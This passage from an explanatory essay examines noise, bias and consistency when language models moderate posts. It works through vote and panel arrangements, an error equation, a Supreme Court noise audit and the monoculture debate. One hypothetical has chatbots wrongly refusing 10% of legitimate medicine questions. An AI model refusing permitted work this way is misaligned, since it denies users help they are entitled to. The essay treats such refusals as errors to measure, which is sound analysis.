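A split vote can also be a reason not to let the models decide. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared these two ways of using repeated answers to research questions. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered.

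In the running example, the panel of A, B and C splits on the joke 91% of the time and on the reply to the councillor 84% of the time, but never on the two clear posts. If 10,000 of the platform's 100,000 monthly reports are borderline posts that resemble the joke and the reply, about 8,750 posts a month would go to human reviewers.

Whether this reduces noise depends on how the people rule. If they always keep both posts, the system variance falls from 0.1201 to 0.0107. If they rule by coin toss, it rises slightly, to 0.1234. The second case is plausible, because the two researchers who assessed such disagreements in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* agreed only a little more often than chance. The auditor should give a sample of split posts to several moderators independently and include their disagreements in the noise figure.

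*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses disagreement between AI agents to find comments that people would also disagree about. One moderator's ruling on such a comment is likely to be noisy, so it makes sense to ask several moderators or refer the question to the policy's owners. The test did not measure how much the agents' answers vary across repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the same comment would go to a person every time.

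Getting a model's stated confidence takes less compute than repeated votes, but its reliability has to be tested for each model. Mazzoni and Failla looked at Bluesky posts on which the models reported a confidence of at least 0.8. Jev was right on 94.3% of these, compared with 86.7% of all posts. Laya was right on 63.4%, slightly below its 66.0% on all posts.

The platform also has to decide how much doubt justifies a review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) balances the cost of a wrong decision against the cost of human review. If a review costs 50 cents and a wrong ruling costs the platform and its users the equivalent of $5, the platform should send a post to a person when the chance of error is above 10%. Even unanimous votes can be wrong, so the platform should also send people a random sample of the posts on which the models agree.

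## Weighing consistency against accuracy

Voting, panels and reasoning can all make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. To check both, the auditor needs correct answers for at least a sample of posts. Suppose the people responsible for the rule against threats decide the correct answers for the four posts in the running example. They decide that the rule covers explicit talk of violence, even in a joke, so posts 1 and 2 should come down. They also decide that calling for an official to leave town is not a threat, so post 3 should stay up. Post 4, the complaint about parking, should also stay up.

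### The error equation

One equation connects noise to accuracy:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To derive it for a single case, let x be a decision, t the correct answer and m the average decision. The error then has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

The first part is how far the decision is from the average, and the second is how far the average is from the correct answer. Squaring both sides gives:

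(x − t)² = (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t)

Because m is the average of all decisions on the case, x − m averages zero and the last term disappears. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the decisions, which is noise², and (m − t)² is bias².

Suppose the right premium for a risk is $12,000, and two underwriters quote $9,000 and $11,000. In thousands of dollars, the errors are −3 and −1, so the mean squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, made up of bias² of 4 and noise² of 1. If both underwriters switched to their average of $10,000, the mean squared error would fall to 4, even though the $11,000 quote would have moved further from the right premium. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, describes this result as counterintuitive but critical to the book's argument, because it justifies reducing variation "almost regardless" of whether the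 average is right.

For yes-or-no decisions, the mean squared error in the equation is the error rate. If a removal counts as 1 and a keep as 0, a correct decision has a squared error of 0 and a wrong one has a squared error of 1. For a post that the platform gets wrong with probability e, bias² is e² and noise² is e(1 − e), which add up to e.

This limits what noise reduction can achieve. The underwriters could remove the noise in their quotes without changing the average quote. A yes-or-no system can reduce its noise on a post only by moving its average removal rate further from 50%, which may make wrong decisions more common. Kahneman told Nesterak that reducing noise "improves accuracy", which is true of quotes that converge on their average, but not of every set of policy decisions.

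### Error rates for the four posts

The table applies the equation to the arrangements from earlier sections, plus a panel whose members all use reasoning.

| Arrangement | Bias² | Noise² | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a random model | 0.1025 | 0.1225 | 22.5% |
| One call to a random model, reasoning on | 0.1389 | 0.1111 | 25.0% |
| Five-run vote by a random model | 0.1143 | 0.1245 | 23.9% |
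| Panel of A, B and C | 0.0949 | 0.1201 | 21.5% |
| Panel of A, B and C, reasoning on | 0.2500 | 0 | 25.0% |

In the first row, the platform is wrong about the joke 50% of the time, about the reply to the councillor 40% of the time, and never about the other two posts, for an average error rate of 22.5% across the four posts.

Turning reasoning on reduces noise but raises the overall error rate. The models correctly remove the joke more often, so the error rate for the joke falls from 50% to 33%. They also wrongly remove the reply to the councillor more often, so the error rate for the reply rises from 40% to 67%. An auditor who measured only noise would have counted reasoning as an improvement.

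The panel with reasoning has no noise. A and B always vote to remove the joke, and A and C always vote to remove the reply to the councillor. The panel is therefore always right about the joke and always wrong about the reply, which gives an error rate of 25%.

The auditor has to calculate bias for each post, square it and then average the squares. With one call to a random model, the platform removes 47.5% of posts when it should remove 50%. This gap understates the bias on individual posts because wrongful removals and wrongful permissions nearly cancel out.

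With correct answers, the auditor can also compare the judges. With reasoning on, only B gets all four posts right. Four posts are far too few for choosing a model, but a platform should first look for such a judge on a larger sample, because switching to it could reduce both bias and noise. The rest of this example assumes that the platform wants to keep all three models to avoid depending on one supplier.

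### Forty Supreme Court cases, twenty rulings each

Real models can also be consistent but inaccurate. *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions* (Ng, Reese and Zeneli, 2025), a pilot audit for a hackathon, gave Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's chat model the facts of 40 US Supreme Court cases. Each model decided 20 times per case whether to rule for the first party.

Llama gave the same ruling all 20 times on every case. DeepSeek departed from its usual ruling in about 12 of its 800 answers. Llama matched the Court's decision in 47.5% of cases and DeepSeek in 45%. By the paper's counts, the Court had ruled for the first party in 28 of the 40 cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 70% of the time. In terms of the error equation, Llama had no occasion noise, and bias accounted for its entire 52.5% error rate.

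The pilot is small, so the 95% interval for Llama's accuracy is wide, from roughly 32% to 63%. The models also read only a short summary of each case, and the "correct" answer was the decision of the majority of the justices. These limitations don't affect the main lesson that a test of repeatability alone would have given Llama a perfect score.

The consistency may be partly due to the prompt. It required the models to give their ruling before their reasons, so a different argument on each call could not change the ruling. Ng and colleagues noticed that the written reasons did vary. Models that reason before they rule might have been less consistent on the same cases.

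### Why consistency matters in its own right

The auditor can't choose an arrangement by its error rate alone, because consistency matters too. Suppose two people post the same reply to the councillor on the same day and the platform removes only one of the posts. The person whose post was removed has a complaint whichever ruling was correct, because the platform treated like cases differently. Kahneman and colleagues make this argument about courts, where a sentence should not depend on which judge gets the case, the judge's mood or the weather.

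Gomez and colleagues compare a classifier whose rulings depend on its random seed to a judge who flips a coin. They argue that such a judge violates procedural justice even when the outcome is legally correct, because the judge isn't following a rule and nobody can tell which rulings came from the coin. Finding out which of a classifier's rulings depend on the seed requires training other versions and comparing them. Gomez and colleagues base their argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows limits on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. They acknowledge that the treaty binds states and does not directly bind companies.

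Consistency also makes rules predictable. If the platform removes a phrase every time, people learn to avoid it or campaign to change the rule, but if it removes the phrase only 40% of the time, they learn very little from a removal about what they may write. Predictability also helps people evade the rules, since someone who finds a wording that a consistent model misses can use it every time. But an inconsistent model does not prevent evasion either, because people can keep trying until it allows what they wrote.

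Appeals also work better when decisions are consistent. Suppose model A reviews all appeals about the reply to the councillor and removes it on 60% of calls. Whatever the user writes, one appeal restores the post 40% of the time and two appeals restore it 64% of the time, so persistence helps more than a good argument. With consistent decisions, a user can point to the rule or to a similar post, and a successful appeal can correct the ruling for everyone.

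Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, see a similar advantage in hiring. If all employers use one algorithm, its effects may be easier to trace, and so discrimination may be easier to detect and remove.

However, equal treatment can mean treating everyone badly. The ordinary panel leaves the reply to the councillor up 64% of the time, while the panel with reasoning always removes it. Switching to reasoning ends the inequality only by removing the replies that would have stayed up. It does nothing for people whose replies would have been removed anyway, so it is hard to see who benefits.

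A defender of consistency can answer that the benefit comes later, because consistent errors are easier to notice. A thousand removals of the same harmless phrase form a visible pattern, but if each post has a 36% chance of removal, a removal looks like bad luck to the user. This is a good answer for platforms that look for such patterns. But a platform that reviews only the posts on which its models disagree will never review the reply to the councillor once the models all agree.

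### When one mistake reaches everyone

A human moderator with a mistaken view of threats affects only the posts they review, while a model that rules on every post repeats its mistake each time the situation arises. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, defends algorithms in government but concedes that they can encode discrimination, either from their inputs or from what they are built to predict. A consistent algorithm that encodes discrimination will repeat it in every similar case.

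The problem grows when many institutions share one system. Hedden and Raghavan trace the best-known version of this objection to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, including the law professor Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman worry less about arbitrary decisions themselves than about arbitrary decisions at scale. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant can try elsewhere. If every employer uses the same algorithm, that reason will count against the applicant everywhere.

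Suppose three companies' chatbots each wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate questions about medicines. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one question in 1,000. If they share one model and it is perfectly consistent, all three refuse 100 in 1,000. Each company would measure a 10% over-refusal rate either way, so its own audit would not reveal the difference.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In the paper's tests, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared general-purpose model, because the method of adapting the model to its task made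 a large difference.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the same pattern in commercial systems, and improving the models mostly did not reduce it. Some of the shared failures were on cases that people also found ambiguous, but this explained only part of the pattern. In hiring, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) connects correlated biases in language models to unequal rates at which applicants are excluded by every employer.

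Using models from several suppliers may not help much, because their errors may be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing in common. A platform should measure the correlation on its own posts, where the correct answer does not depend on future events.

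### Do shared systems exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without a job. If three people apply for two jobs, one misses out however the employers rank them. A given applicant's chance of missing out is one-third whether the employers share one random ranking (2 of the 6 possible orders) or each use a separate one (12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders).

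This reply depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, an applicant would have a better chance with several different algorithms than with one. They consider this unrealistic for jobs because it assumes that using different algorithms creates more vacancies. But moderation and refusal decisions usually have no fixed number of places. A platform has no quota of posts to keep, and a chatbot that answers one user's question can still answer another's. Their main reply therefore does not answer the objection to shared systems for policy decisions.

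A more relevant objection is that variety also helps people with bad intentions. Suppose the three chatbots each wrongly answer 10% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will answer about 27% of these requests. If all three used the same consistent model, the figure would be 10%. Whether variety is good on balance depends on how harmful wrongful refusals are compared with wrongful answers, and on how many people will try a second chatbot.

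Variety can also add information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. Separate methods make different mistakes, so together they contain more information about the applicants. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single system can pool that information. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared ranking based on the average of the employers' estimates did best, separate rankings came a close second, and a shared ranking based on one estimate did worst. This supports using a panel, but the errors in the simulated estimates were independent, and language models' errors may not be.

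Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the further objection that a system that always makes the same choice learns nothing about the alternative. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, each person picking whichever had done better so far. People who all shared the same information ended up wrong about the better option more often than people split into groups that learned independently. Likewise, a platform that removes every call for an official to leave town will never find out whether allowing such calls does any harm.

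A platform could learn this by leaving up a small random sample and watching what happens. Creel goes further and favours adding some randomness to employers' screening, so that no one's application fails everywhere for the same reason. Both proposals deliberately treat similar cases differently. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) supports deliberate variety where uniform outcomes would do more harm than arbitrary ones, but reports that the people subject to such decisions strongly dislike randomness. A platform that uses randomness should disclose it and limit it to posts where either ruling is defensible.

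### The costs that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein concede

*Noise* examines seven objections to reducing noise. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the book still concludes that noise reduction is "a worthy and even an urgent goal".

SuperSummary's study guide to the book lists several drawbacks that the book acknowledges. Reducing noise can introduce bias, as it would if every doctor in a hospital prescribed aspirin for every illness. Some variation lets people feel heard and leaves room for new values to develop. People also dislike being treated as cogs in a machine, and strict procedures can damage creativity and morale.

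US judges raised similar complaints about the sentencing guidelines that Congress introduced in 1984. Kate Stith, a law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal judge, argued that "no mechanical solution can satisfy the demands of justice". Kahneman told Nesterak that after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its earlier level and the judges were happier.

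Only some of these drawbacks apply to models. Morale and creativity matter for human moderators, but they are not reasons to want a model's rulings on threats to vary. The aspirin problem applies fully, and the panel with reasoning is an example of it. Users may also want someone to hear their side. A human appeal would give them that, but occasion noise does not, because random changes in a ruling do not depend on anything they wrote.

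The concern about new values is more serious. Human moderators may gradually read a rule differently as attitudes change, while a model with a fixed version and prompt will keep applying the old reading. The platform can deal with this by reviewing the rule regularly and changing it openly. Everyone then gets the new rule on the same day, which is an advantage over gradual drift.

### Disagreement about values

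Some differences between judges come from values on which reasonable people disagree. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, argues that defining noise as "unwanted" variation avoids the questions of who decides what is unwanted and why lenient judges should count as noisy when average ones do not. In an audit, the judges' average is only a reference point for measuring spread. If B is right about the reply to the councillor, moving B towards A and C would make the models agree on a mistake.

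The error equation has the same difficulty. Prospect points out that, by the book's own account, the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because they have no true value to measure errors against. Deciding whether a joke about killing a friend is a threat is partly an evaluative judgment. The error rates above therefore measure departures from the policy owners' decisions, and people who reject those decisions can reasonably reject the error rates too.

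But a disagreement about values does not justify leaving the result to chance. If half of all users would allow the joke and half would not, removing it on half the calls satisfies neither group. A platform can let communities set their own rules on jokes, as long as users know which rule applies where they post. If it needs one rule for everyone, it can publish the interpretation it chose and its reasons for rejecting the other. Either approach can greatly reduce noise without treating the losing side as mistaken.

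### Pricing mistakes and unequal treatment

Wrongful removal, wrongful permission and unequal treatment harm different people, so a single error rate can't show which arrangement is best. Prospect quotes the book's example of a company estimating how much weight an elevator can carry, where an estimate that is too low costs money but one that is too high could kill people. In content moderation, leaving up a real threat may be much worse than wrongly removing a joke, and wrongly removing criticism of an official may be worse than any mistake about spam.

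The platform can compare its options in five steps:

1. Settle the correct answers for a sample of posts, and mark those on which experts disagree.
2. For each arrangement, count wrongful removals, wrongful permissions and reversals per 1,000 decisions, weighted to match real traffic. A reversal is a decision that would come out differently if the same arrangement ruled on the post again.
3. Ask the policy's owners, and if possible the users affected, to set a range of prices for each of the three before they see which arrangement wins.
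4. Calculate the total cost of each arrangement at several prices in that range.
5. Find the prices at which the ranking changes, then repeat the calculation with the rival answers for disputed posts.

The weight given to a reversal should reflect only the unfairness of leaving a ruling to chance. The other two weights already cover the harm of a wrong decision, so including that harm here would count it twice.

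For the running example, with the four posts equally common, the counts per 1,000 decisions are:

| Arrangement | Wrongful removals | Wrongful permissions | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a random model | 100 | 125 | 245 |
| One call to a random model, reasoning on | 167 | 83 | 222 |
| Five-run vote by a random model | 114 | 125 | 249 |
| Panel | 90 | 125 | 240 |
| Panel, reasoning on | 250 | 0 | 0 |

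The panel does at least as well as a single call or a five-run vote in every column, so neither of those can win at any prices. A random model with reasoning never wins either, because one of the two panels is always cheaper. (This ignores the cost of the calls themselves, and a panel needs three per post.) The choice is therefore between the two panels:

| Wrongful removal | Wrongful permission | Reversal | Panel | Panel, reasoning on |
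|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $0 | $215 | $250 |
| $3 | $1 | $0 | $395 | $750 |
| $1 | $3 | $0 | $465 | $250 |
| $1 | $1 | $0.50 | $335 | $250 |
| $3 | $1 | $0.50 | $515 | $750 |

If reversals cost nothing, the panel with reasoning becomes cheaper once a wrongful permission costs more than 1.28 times as much as a wrongful removal. If both kinds of mistake cost $1, it becomes cheaper once a reversal costs about 15 cents. If a wrongful removal costs $3 and a wrongful permission $1, that threshold rises to about $1.48. These thresholds are more useful to the policy's owners than naming one panel as better, because owners who can't agree on an exact cost may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

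The totals can hide how unevenly the mistakes are distributed. The panel with reasoning has no reversals, but it wrongly removes every copy of the reply to the councillor. The ordinary panel's worst result is a 50% error rate on the joke. The auditor should report the highest error rate for any type of post next to the total. The platform may also want to give more weight to mistakes that always affect the same people, such as critics of local officials.

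The last step, using the rival answers, matters most for consistent systems. Suppose each mistake costs $1 and reversals cost nothing. If the owners had decided that the joke was allowed, the panel with reasoning would cost $500 instead of $250, because it always removes the joke. If they had decided that both the joke and the reply to the councillor were threats, that panel would cost nothing. The ordinary panel costs between $215 and $285 however the owners settle the two posts. A platform that is unsure of its answers therefore takes a bigger risk with a consistent panel, and should settle those answers before adopting one.
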